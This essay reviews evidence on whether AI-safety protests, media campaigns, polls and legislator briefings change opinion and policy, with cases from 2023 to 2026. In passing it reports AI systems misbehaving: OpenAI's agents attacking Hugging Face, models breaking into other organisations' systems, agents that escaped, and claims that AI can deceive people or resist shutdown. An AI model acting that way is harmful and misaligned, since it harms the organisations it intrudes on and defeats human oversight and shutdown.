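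A campaign that can bring out 3.5% of a country must already be extremely popular, and its popularity may explain both the crowds and the victory. Rainfall studies try to avoid this problem. The rule also rests on few cases, because very few campaigns have ever been that large. Chenoweth has since identified exceptions, including the 2011 uprising in Bahrain, and warns against treating the figure as a guarantee.

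### From national rallies to a few hundred people

The protests in the weather studies were all large, national and American, and most voters already had opinions about their subjects. A London march about the risk of extinction from AI has almost none of these features.

The most obvious difference between the Tea Party rallies and the AI marches is scale. The rallies drew an average of about 800 people per county, so a single rally often wasn't much larger than an AI march, but hundreds took place on the same day, many in small places. The 300 or so people on the London march of February 2026 made up about 0.003% of the city's population. The average share for the Tea Party rallies was around fifty times higher.

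If each of those 300 marchers had brought in 12.6 votes, which is a generous assumption, the total would have been about 3,800, or roughly 50 in each of London's 75 parliamentary constituencies. Very few seats are decided by a margin that small.

It's also unclear who would have received the votes. People inspired by the Tea Party could vote Republican, and those who cared about the Women's March could vote for a woman. No large British or American party has made an AI pause its policy, and the MPs who support a ban on superintelligence come from several parties, so a protester who wants to vote for a pause may have no candidate to choose. Until that changes, protests are more likely to influence politicians through letters, meetings and the press than through elections, and the weather studies provide much less evidence about those other routes.

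The public's unfamiliarity with AI risk could help or hurt protests. Most Americans in 2009 already had a view on taxes, so the organizers of the rallies only had to get people to act on it. People marching about extinction first have to explain why a computer program might kill everyone. But people who haven't chosen a side on AI may be easier to persuade than those who have been arguing about taxes for decades. Dickens notes that protests as popular as the ones he reviewed can't have been far outside the Overton window, and that more radical demands might backfire. A pause has majority support in American polls, so it isn't obviously radical, though the claim that AI could cause human extinction may sound more extreme than the policy.

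The effect of protests also depends on the country. Social Change Lab's review included a study of 30 European countries that found no overall link between protests and election results. In western Europe, protests during hard economic times were linked to governing parties losing votes. But a result that appears only in part of the data is more likely to be due to chance, and the study couldn't show that the protests caused the losses. British campaigners have no European equivalent of the Tea Party research to rely on.

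The largest gap in the evidence comes from what academics choose to study. Social Change Lab looked at unusually influential movements, generally with at least 1,000 active participants, because it wanted to know what protests can achieve at their best. Its researchers found almost no studies of small protests, although most protests are small. They also believe that most movements achieve little and a few achieve a great deal. If so, we can't learn much about what the next march will do by averaging the famous cases.

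Some famous movements were also small once, and their early marches might have looked just as futile. The Tea Party research on building an organisation is therefore probably the part that applies best to AI, because gaining new organisers, donors and repeat protesters doesn't depend on a national election or a friendly party. A march of 300 that produces 30 active members could be worth holding even if no politician notices it, provided those members later do something that politicians notice.

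Nobody has yet tested whether AI marches do this. The rainfall method won't help for now, because it needs hundreds of protests on one day, and Stop The AI Race planned rallies in only about 20 cities. Organisers could record who comes to a march for the first time and how many of them are active six months later. They could also invite a random half of their mailing list to the march by phone and the other half only by email. If the people they phoned were more likely to attend and later did more for the campaign, the march would be a plausible reason, though the phone call might be another.

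## Do media campaigns change minds, and does opinion change policy?

Most voters will never see an AI march, so campaigners also try to reach them through books, films, adverts and the news. In ordinary election campaigns, a single message usually changes opinions only slightly, and the change soon fades. Opinions about AI seem easier to change because fewer people have made up their minds. But most people who agree with the campaigners care more about other problems, so governments can often ignore their views on AI.

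### How much do campaigns persuade voters?

The best evidence comes from field experiments. A campaign contacts a random selection of voters, and researchers later compare them with the voters it left alone. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 studies of American campaigns and added nine experiments of their own. The existing studies gave these averages:

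| Type of contact | Average effect on votes (percentage points) | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| General election, last two months | +0.13 | −0.29 to +0.55 |
| General election, earlier, measured straight away | +2.13 | −0.20 to +4.45 |
| General election, earlier, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to +1.35 |
| Party primary | +4.51 | −1.40 to +10.42 |
| Ballot measure | +3.23 | +1.44 to +5.03 |

In the last two months before a general election, campaigns won over about one voter in 800, which is close to zero. Nine new experiments tested doorstep conversations, which should persuade people better than leaflets, but these also had no effect on average. Earlier contact seemed more effective when researchers surveyed people immediately afterwards, but the effect had disappeared by later surveys. Campaigns did much better on ballot measures, in which people vote on a proposed law, winning over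 about three voters in 100. The estimate for party primaries is higher but too imprecise to rely on.

Kalla and Broockman think party labels explain much of the difference. By the end of a general election, voters have heard both sides, and most can follow their party. A ballot measure has no party label, so a new argument can still matter. Campaigns did persuade some people in general elections when a candidate held unusually unpopular views and the opposing campaign worked hard to find voters who might be swayed by learning about them.

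Advertising has similarly small effects. In *The small effects of political advertising are small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 campaign adverts on 34,000 people over 29 weeks of the 2016 American presidential campaign. They showed people either campaign adverts or an advert for car insurance. On average, a campaign advert moved opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, though the effect on voting intentions could be due to chance.

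The researchers found little sign of the large effects on the right audience that advertisers often say a small average hides. Attacks worked about as well as praise, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded in similar ways. In a separate field experiment, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) showed people online adverts more than 1.1 million times and also found only a small effect on actual votes.

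Deep canvassing does better. A canvasser talks with a voter for about ten minutes, asking about the voter's own experiences and listening without judging instead of reading out arguments. In a Miami experiment that Broockman and Kalla published in 2016, these conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. But each conversation takes up a trained canvasser's time. The method also draws on voters' memories, such as being judged unfairly, and few people have a memory that resembles losing control of AI.

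People's views on AI are probably more like their views on a ballot measure than on a presidential election. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found limited knowledge of AI, widespread pessimism about its effect on jobs and substantial demand for government action. But AI hadn't become a strongly polarising issue in these countries. Campaigns may therefore persuade more people now than they could later.

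However, people voting on a ballot measure can act on a new opinion within days. Someone who changes their mind about AI may wait years for a chance to vote on it, and by then politicians and AI companies will probably have given them reasons to change it back.

### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants saw five news headlines with short opening texts about extinction, present harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences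 in tone wouldn't affect the results.

Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, about five times the effect of the presidential adverts on opinions of a candidate. This comparison is rough, because the two teams asked different questions. The effect was also weaker when the third experiment used a ten-point scale, and that weaker result could have been due to chance. Still, the comparison fits the idea that people change their minds more easily about unfamiliar subjects.

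Reading about extinction did not consistently distract people from AI's present harms. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The larger third experiment found no such difference. People still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than extinction, whichever headlines they had read.

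Campaigners who talk about extinction therefore probably don't make their audience care less about bias or misinformation. But the experiments couldn't show whether extinction crowds out other subjects on newspaper front pages or in ministers' schedules, where it is harder to fit in two subjects than it is for a reader to worry about both.

### Which harms make people want to act?

Social Change Lab's 2026 trial tested 11 arguments about AI on 3,467 people and measured their willingness to act, not their beliefs. The lab's researchers report in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026) that AI's damage to the environment had the strongest effect. Extinction came last. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, it scored 14 on the trial's index, compared with 100 for the environment, 58 for job losses and 38 for harm to relationships. The index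 shows the order of the arguments better than their strength, since a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act.

More than a quarter of the participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, but this figure covers the whole trial, so it doesn't show that people who read about the environment signed more often than people who read about extinction.

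Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. That may help explain the ranking, because it's easier to be angry with a company for using a town's water than to be angry about a future accident. But the researchers didn't randomly assign who was made angry, so people who were already inclined to act may have been angrier. In their article, the researchers also ask foundations to fund campaigns against data centres, so they had a reason to welcome the result.

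Messages about extinction also came last in an American test, but this time messages about jobs came first, closely followed by those about children. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in October 2025. In each question, people chose the most and least compelling of four messages.

The test didn't include a message about the environment, which might have beaten the one about jobs. In focus groups, people cared about their jobs but rarely saw a political solution, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This may be why the jobs message came first when people compared messages, but scored only 58 in the British trial.

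Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons for the poor result on extinction: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. The test didn't check any of these explanations. Some of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, a group that studies how to mobilise the public on AI.

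Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that most people think extinction is unlikely. If people can't bear to think about extinction, campaigners have a good reason to talk about something else. But if people doubt the danger is real, new evidence could make the same message more effective. Both message tests took place before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

*AI message testing August 2026* (Engagious, 2026), a newer set of notes from a consultancy, describes how people responded to scripts for and against AI safety measures. People didn't believe many of the claims about miraculous progress in health in the script against these measures. Some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, but most of them supported a binding international agreement. That is encouraging for groups that want a treaty, although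 the notes are weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

The best subject also depends on what a campaigner wants people to do. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Social Change Lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat. A campaigner might therefore talk about weapons to alarm people, but about water to get signatures.

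Campaigners could also talk less about harms and more about what people have already achieved. Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *How to motivate collective action on climate* describes a test of 17 ways to encourage Americans to join collective action on climate change, with more than 30,000 participants. Examples of successful past action made people more willing to take part, while guilt did not, according to Stanford University's *Research reveals keys to inspiring collective climate action* (2026). AI campaigners have fewer victories to cite, but they could cite those of other movements.

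Since early persuasion faded in the election studies, researchers should also check whether the effects of AI messages last. This wouldn't cost much. Social Change Lab's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people. Surveying the same people again a month later would show how many still held their new opinion and how many had acted on it.

### How wording changes the polls

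Polls show large majorities in favour of regulating AI. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) found that 85% of British adults wanted stronger AI safety laws and only 10% had confidence in voluntary guidelines. In the United States, 80% of respondents to an October 2025 Gallup poll wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. In a King's College London survey of more than 4,500 students, young adults, employers and members of the public, seven in ten were worried about the economic effects of job losses from AI (Euronews, 2026).

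These figures depend partly on the answers people can choose from. In early 2026, the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity that campaigns for safe AI, asked about regulation, and the most popular choice was a balanced approach that would keep people safe and allow innovation. But when it offered only minimal or strict rules, 69% chose strict rules (*Safe AI Campaign Research Report*, 2026). A campaigner for tough laws and an AI company could each quote the result that supports their position.

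American polls have a similar problem. They consistently find more people concerned than excited about AI, as *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* notes. But when a poll offers "equally concerned and excited" as an answer, many people choose it.

The 2023 polls that found majority support in the United States for a pause are now old, and they probably overstate how many people would support one in a real political fight. It's easy to agree to a pause before hearing its drawbacks, such as slower medical research or a Chinese lead. Gallup did mention slower development in its question, but it asked about rules that might slow AI down, which are much less drastic than a halt.

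The trend in public concern is unclear. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites the Seismic Foundation as finding that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same foundation's survey, among others, as evidence that concern has held steady at around 60%. The two figures may come from different questions. Until someone compares answers to identically worded questions, campaigners shouldn't claim that public concern is rising or falling.

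AI also looks like a higher priority when the pollster brings it up. In July 2025, researchers gave Australians a list of possible threats, and 77% rated the use of AI to attack people and businesses as a moderate or major threat. According to Startup Daily, no other threat on the list scored higher. But people attacking others with AI is a different danger from AI escaping human control.

The Seismic Foundation surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries the month before and found that AI was much less prominent among their concerns. Without prompting, people ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

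Opinions about data centres seem stronger. In a 2026 Gallup poll, 71% of Americans opposed having an AI data centre built in their area, including 48% who strongly opposed it. Only 53% opposed living near a nuclear power plant. People most often gave environmental reasons for opposing data centres, though, so probably very few were thinking about extinction.

### A bestseller, a documentary and paid videos

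Sales and views measure how many people a campaign reached, not how many it persuaded. Some people who bought *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 bestseller, must already have agreed with its argument, and others may never have finished it.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) offers some evidence on whether public events change minds. In March 2026, 89 people answered the same questions before and after a talk and discussion about the book at Harvard University. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would kill or severely disempower humanity rose from 50% to 70%. The share who thought that reducing this risk should be a global priority had little room to rise, and went from 93% to 96%.

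People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates the most, with 60% raising them and none lowering them. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 20% lowered it. This fits the election research, in which people were hardest to persuade once they had heard the arguments.

However, the study isn't strong evidence that the book changes minds, because the audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and people answered right after hearing the case. It also measured the effect of an event with speakers and questions, rather than the effect of reading the book.

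Films have the same problem, because people choose which ones to see. *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the dangers and promise of AI, reached American cinemas in March 2026. A survey of people leaving the cinema couldn't separate the film's effect on their views from their reasons for buying tickets.

Trippenbach and colleagues point to films that they think raised the salience of an issue, including *An Inconvenient Truth* on climate change and *Blackfish* on captive killer whales. Both are famous partly because they succeeded, so they are weak evidence of what a typical documentary does.

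Campaigners also pay YouTube creators to make videos about AI risk. These can reach viewers who wouldn't buy a book about extinction, but view counts measure only reach. If a video were as persuasive as the average presidential advert, and we take the 0.7-point estimate at face value, it would change the minds of about 7,000 in a million viewers. At the rate for ballot measures, it would change about 32,000. A long video about an unfamiliar danger might do better than either, but many of the people it persuaded could return to their old opinion before they could act on the new one.

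Search data give some reason to doubt that press coverage alone creates a movement. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the 2023 open letters and the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of a teenager, Adam Raine. Raine's story apparently led more people to look up AI regulation than years of expert warnings had. However, people can learn about a subject without searching for it, and the data predate the Hugging Face attack.

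### When do governments follow public opinion?

Researchers disagree about how far governments do what voters want. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with American policy on nearly 1,800 questions over two decades. After accounting for what rich people and organised interest groups wanted, they found that the wishes of average citizens had almost no effect. Critics reply that rich and middle-income Americans agree on most questions, which makes it hard to tell which group the government was following.

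Few voters probably paid close attention to most of those questions. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that money prevails while a policy is technical and obscure, but that votes can outweigh it once the policy affects elections. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite research suggesting that officials and organised interests mostly decide policy when the public pays little attention to an issue. If so, a campaign could raise support for an AI law from 70% to 85% with almost no effect on policy, while a smaller group that voted on the issue might get a response.

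Organised opponents have the advantage as long as the public pays little attention to the issue. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* counts 3,570 registered federal lobbyists on AI in the United States. In Britain, AI companies and their allies have held more than 530 meetings at ministerial level and outnumbered every other voice by 8.7 to one. Some of these meetings may have been about investment or safety, so the count doesn't measure how hard the companies fought regulation. But it does show how often they can answer campaigners' arguments when voters aren't following the issue.

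A Dutch dispute over a data centre shows how opinion can overcome this advantage. In 2021, Meta proposed a large data centre outside Zeewolde, and the council approved it that December despite protests and a petition. Local elections then gave a majority to a party that opposed the project. The Dutch Senate blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed, the government stopped new developments of that size, and by July 2022 Meta had given up. Waging Nonviolence contrasts this with Ireland, where the grid operator stopped new connections around Dublin in 2021 because it feared blackouts. That halt lapsed in December 2025, and campaigners had no political victory to defend.

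The Zeewolde campaign had advantages that a campaign against superintelligence lacks. Residents knew where Meta wanted to build, the company needed land and permission, and voters could remove the councillors who had approved the plan. OpenAI doesn't need a council's approval to train its next model. Opposition to data centres could still slow AI by limiting computing power, but companies can build elsewhere, and a company that solved the water problem might win over many opponents.

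A campaign about a narrower harm can sometimes produce a broad law. In Britain, public anger about harmful social media content after the death of the teenager Molly Russell helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which lets the regulator, Ofcom, extend its rules as new dangers appear. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* suggests that AI campaigns could follow the same route, since laws on present harms may require testing, incident reports and independent oversight that would also help with extinction risk. It calls this overlap the least proven part of its argument. A regulator that checks how chatbots talk to children would have some power over AI companies, but it might not have the staff or legal authority to examine an unreleased model for hidden goals.

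Public attention isn't always enough to change policy, either. American campaigners for gun control have had a lot of it since the Parkland school shooting in 2018, but Congress has passed only modest measures. The two parties disagree about guns, and both sides of the debate are well organised.

AI could also become a partisan issue. Kalla and Broockman's results suggest that people are most open to persuasion before they know their party's position, but parties have a strong reason to disagree on issues that decide elections. Campaigners who make AI matter more to voters may therefore make it harder to persuade those they haven't yet reached. They have a better chance of avoiding this if they first gain supporters in every major party.

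## What have AI protests and campaigns achieved so far?

No AI company or government has agreed to an AI pause because protesters demanded one. OpenAI's two short pauses in 2026 followed its own security failures. Campaigners have had more success with legislators, especially in Britain, where a small team got more than a hundred of them to sign a warning about extinction. The legislators who wrote the AI safety laws in California and New York, and the policy groups that helped them, contributed more to those laws than protesters did. Officials have given AI much more attention since the summer of 2026, but they had dangerous incidents as well as campaigners to respond to.

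### Letters and hunger strikes, 2023 to 2025

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no company stopped. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. PauseAI held its first protest in May 2023, a small one outside a Microsoft office in Brussels.

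Another text from that May was more useful to campaigners. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. The sentence was easy to sign because it asked for no particular policy, and it changed nothing directly. But ControlAI now cites it in the first line of the statement it asks British legislators to support, so it still helps campaigners in private meetings.

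In September 2025 two activists began hunger strikes. Guido Reichstadter spent about a month outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, demanding that the company stop building more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi spent a week outside Google DeepMind in London, asking its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop if the others did. Neither got what he asked for. According to Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026), a Bloomberg journalist asked Hassabis about a collective pause in January 2026, and he replied, "I think so." Trazzi's group cites this answer on its website. It is the closest thing to a result from the hunger strikes, but Hassabis may already have held that view, and his answer did not commit the company to anything.

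In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Within a year, legislators in Britain and the United States had introduced bills for such a ban. The statement probably made a ban look more respectable, although ControlAI had already been talking to British legislators for almost a year when it was published.

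### The marches of 2026

| Date | Place | Turnout | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | London | About 300 at the peak, or 500 over the day by one organiser's count | Heads of AI companies publicly support a pause |
| March | San Francisco | Nearly 200, by the organiser's count | Each company commits to pausing if the others do |
| 11 July | San Francisco | Between 200 and 400 | The same |
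| 17 September | San Francisco | Somewhere in the dozens | A pause, a treaty and a local state of emergency |
| 20 October | About 50 American cities and campuses | About two dozen at the San Francisco site | A freeze on AI development |
| 14 November | San Francisco | About 150 | A treaty between the United States and China |
| Late November | London | "Hundreds" | A pause and tighter regulation |

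Crowd counts are rough. For the July march, Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices* repeats the *San Francisco Chronicle*'s figure of just over 200, while Financial Express puts the crowd at about 400. *San Francisco*, on the German party news site RF-News, gives about 350. Even 400 is tiny for a protest in a large city. London protests have grown, though, since the summer of 2025, when a PauseAI protest there drew only a few dozen people, according to Transformer.

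The July march happened to fall on the day OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face, before anyone outside the companies knew about the attack. Turnout in San Francisco fell afterwards, although Social Change Lab expects shocking events to amplify existing movements. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen protesters at the September march, which was on a Thursday, when many people were at work. But the November march was on a Saturday, as July's had been, and enikos.gr reports only about 150 protesters.

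The attack may still have helped in ways that crowd sizes don't measure. At least six groups organised the July march, and a smaller coalition could explain the smaller crowd in November. In London, "hundreds" could mean more or fewer people than in February. Still, there's no sign that the summer's incidents brought large numbers of new people to the protests.

The protesters' demands changed more than their numbers did. In July, Stop The AI Race demanded only that the head of every major AI company promise to pause if all the others credibly did the same. By September the group also wanted a global treaty. It wanted San Francisco's mayor to declare a state of emergency and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to quit, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). In November it appealed to Donald Trump and Xi Jinping shortly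 before their summit in Shenzhen.

This shift made sense because the companies' leaders were by then saying they wanted to slow down together. Trazzi told reporters in September that the US government had rebuffed the leaders when they asked for regulation. But the marches probably didn't change the leaders' minds. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had directly answered the group's demands by July, and Dario Amodei's September essay on slowing down followed public warnings from his former staff.

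### Fifty rallies with different complaints

The October walkout was the first attempt at a national day of action in the United States. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports that the organiser was Irreplaceable, a group that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions had launched in August. About two dozen people came to the San Francisco rally. If that was typical of the roughly 50 sites, around 1,200 people took part nationwide, but some campuses may have drawn far more.

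The partners in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* may matter more than the turnout. They include the trade union National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement, and Women's March. These groups have members, staff and lobbying experience that the AI groups lack, and all of them publicly backed the demand for a freeze.

Irreplaceable's appeal featured extinction prominently, opening with warnings from people who build AI, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, who wrote that AI might kill everyone. Many participants had other concerns. Students at a Florida university worried about surveillance, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*. The organiser in Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* wanted a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres. In Boston 25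 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026), the president of a teachers' union asked for "educators, not ed-tech".

Anton Leicht had predicted this kind of drift. A state could satisfy the Denver protesters by restricting data centres, and the Boston teachers by keeping chatbots out of classrooms, without stopping OpenAI from training its next model. But a nurses' union would probably never have joined a campaign only about superintelligence.

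### Briefing legislators one at a time

ControlAI took a quieter approach and began contacting British legislators in late 2024, without knowing anyone in Parliament. According to García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, two staff members usually meet a legislator and explain the danger, including that AI systems can deceive people or resist shutdown without being programmed to. They then ask the legislator to sign a public statement.

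The short statement cites the experts' warning about extinction. It distinguishes useful specialised AI from superintelligence, which it calls a threat to national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. It does not ask for a ban, which ControlAI raised later, once legislators knew the subject.

García Martínez gave 140 first briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, all but 14 of them to legislators in person. About 42% were with MPs and 35% with members of the House of Lords. The rest were with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

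When ControlAI first showed the statement to MPs and their staff, they said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". Social Change Lab's message trial, in which extinction came last, would have suggested the same. But a message that fails with the public may still work in a briefing, because a legislator can question two informed people in private rather than just read a paragraph in an online survey.

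The first ten legislators were the hardest for ControlAI to sign up. After 40 or 50 had signed, they began introducing ControlAI to colleagues. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed, including 93 at Westminster, or roughly 6% of the two Houses. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza reports that nearly half of the legislators who had a meeting and weren't already supporters went on to sign. Even if each of the 160 or so meetings had been a first meeting with one such legislator, they would account for only about 80 signatures. The other 45 legislators must have signed without a meeting or before one, so they may have needed little persuading.

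Public pressure played only a small part. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures. That is at least a thousand emails per signature, though some emails may have helped to secure a meeting.

### Is 125 signatures a lot?

lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and concluded that it was among the fastest and cheapest. At Westminster it gained about 70 supporters a year with roughly three staff. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, gained about 45 a year. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the EU, signed up 87 MPs in its first year, but it started with a sympathetic press and a well-connected leadership.

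The two belong to a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded, and they let ControlAI comment on their draft. They disclose this, but their judgements still need a close look. They rate signing the statement as a demanding request, on a par with backing Zero Hour's bill. Yet signing it means asking the government to keep a promise it has already made, which shouldn't be very hard for a Labour MP. Signatures also came more slowly after the first hundred. ControlAI passed that number in December 2025, about a year after it started, and added some 25 in the next five months. Its staff may have moved on to drafting laws by then, or the easiest people to persuade may have signed first.

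Friends of the Earth's 2005 Big Ask campaign is a useful comparison because it ended in a law. It got 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, a weaker commitment than ControlAI's statement, and the Climate Change Act followed within three and a half years. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs and more than a hundred organisations joined the campaign. ControlAI's supporters in Parliament have far less backing from the public and other organisations.

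### What followed in Parliament

The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026, one of them about an international moratorium. In March, Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill. He had drafted it with ControlAI's advice, and 11 MPs from three parties sponsored it. The amendment would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* points out that it could also have put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time.

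MPs finished with the cyber security bill in June without adding that power. In September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, whom ControlAI lists among its supporters, tried to add a similar one in the Lords. The government rejected the idea on 11 September. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026), the government said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home wouldn't stop people building or misusing them elsewhere.

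Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence three days earlier. It would create criminal offences, with large fines or prison sentences, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). ControlAI wrote the bill, so this is one case in which a campaign's effect is easy to see. The government refused to support it but left open the possibility of narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Parliament scheduled the next debate for 13 November, and Mondaq expected the bill to get little further.

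One reason for these refusals may be that ControlAI mostly briefed people who don't make government policy. While it was recruiting backbenchers, it had about one documented meeting with a minister, compared with at least 530 for AI companies and their allies. It did also brief the prime minister's office.

ControlAI's work abroad is more recent. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) puts the total at 279 legislators in several countries by March 2026 and credits the group with a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where two of its staff testified. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but the bill conflicts with the Trump administration's policy, and Republicans control Congress.

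### Who got the state laws passed?

Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 53 with the support of several advocacy groups, including the Secure AI Project and Encode, which began as a youth campaign. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill and asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener revised SB 53 to match it. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it that September.

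New York's RAISE Act, which also makes AI companies publish safety plans and report serious incidents, became law in a similar way. State legislators Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes wrote it, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law.

Neither marches nor the attack on Hugging Face can explain these laws, because both governors had signed before the first march of 300 people and well before the attack. Reports in August 2025 of suicides linked to chatbots may have made Newsom more eager to sign something, but Wiener had settled most of SB 53 by then.

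The legislators and policy groups therefore deserve most of the credit for the laws passing. They worked mainly inside the legislative process, drafting, testifying and negotiating, though groups such as Encode also campaigned in public. The influence of AI companies is the best explanation for why the laws are mild. SB 53 requires safety protocols that the leading companies were already publishing, and it doesn't require audits. Staff at AI companies had written safety frameworks that legislators could use as a model, and the industry could hardly call these unworkable.

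### The White House accord

AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, and Trump has opposed binding rules. The most likely reason for the accord's timing is the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted to that summer, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems.

The accord looks more like the companies' own proposals than anything protesters wanted. Amodei had already proposed outside evaluators, and OpenAI later counted its contracts with such evaluators as meeting the accord. The people who marched in San Francisco that month asked for a pause and a treaty, neither of which is in the accord.

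Public opinion may have had some influence, because congressional elections were weeks away and the White House had a reason to show worried voters that it was doing something. But politicians can learn what voters think from polls, so that influence need not have depended on a march of a few dozen people.

### Did incidents or campaigners move officials?

CeSIA's co-founder says the release of Claude Mythos and Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War over military uses of its models each did more to wake people up to AI than any open letter. A colleague replied that outside pressure may have made it possible for insiders to get anything done. The co-founder partly agreed, since English-language press coverage of AI risk had given him many opportunities, but he said someone still had to act on them.

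British events in 2026 fit his view quite well. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament on 7 September what the government was doing about fast-improving AI and "a series of recent incidents". He described cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute. Two months later, the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that such incidents had damaged trust in AI. By contrast, more than a hundred legislators had backed ControlAI's statement by December 2025, and the government still hadn't introduced the AI law it had promised.

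But officials have reasons to cite incidents even when campaigners influenced their decisions, because a minister who responds to a break-in looks responsible, while giving way to a pressure group makes him look weak. Officials' public explanations therefore tend to overstate the role of incidents.

The order of events also suggests that campaigners deserve some credit. Sobel proposed the shutdown power in March, four months before the attack on Hugging Face. By the time the attack made the idea seem urgent, it already had a legal text and sponsors in three parties. In November the committee listed the lack of a "power to stop" among ten gaps in British law. The committee may have taken this from the campaign or reached it independently, since a shutdown power is an obvious thing to want after AI agents have escaped. Many policy groups had already recommended filling most of the other gaps,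 such as the lack of incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

Warnings from AI company staff in the same week were a third possible influence. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and Hubinger then wrote that AI could kill everyone. The prime minister acknowledged "risks to national security" soon afterwards, according to LBC. The Labour MP Darren Jones wrote an open letter calling for the United Nations to intervene, and argued that governments had to step in whether or not the warnings were genuine. The minister's statement, Sobel's bill and the resignation all came within two days, so timing alone can't show which of them mattered.

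García Martínez herself gives the briefings only part of the credit. She thinks visible harms, such as sexualised deepfake images, and the speed of AI progress also made legislators more willing to listen.

Incidents probably best explain when the British government started paying attention, while campaigning explains some of the specific proposals it then had to answer. The government has so far rejected the two boldest, so there is little policy yet to credit to either. If officials needed both a shock and a prepared proposal to act, there is also no sensible way to assign each a percentage of the credit.

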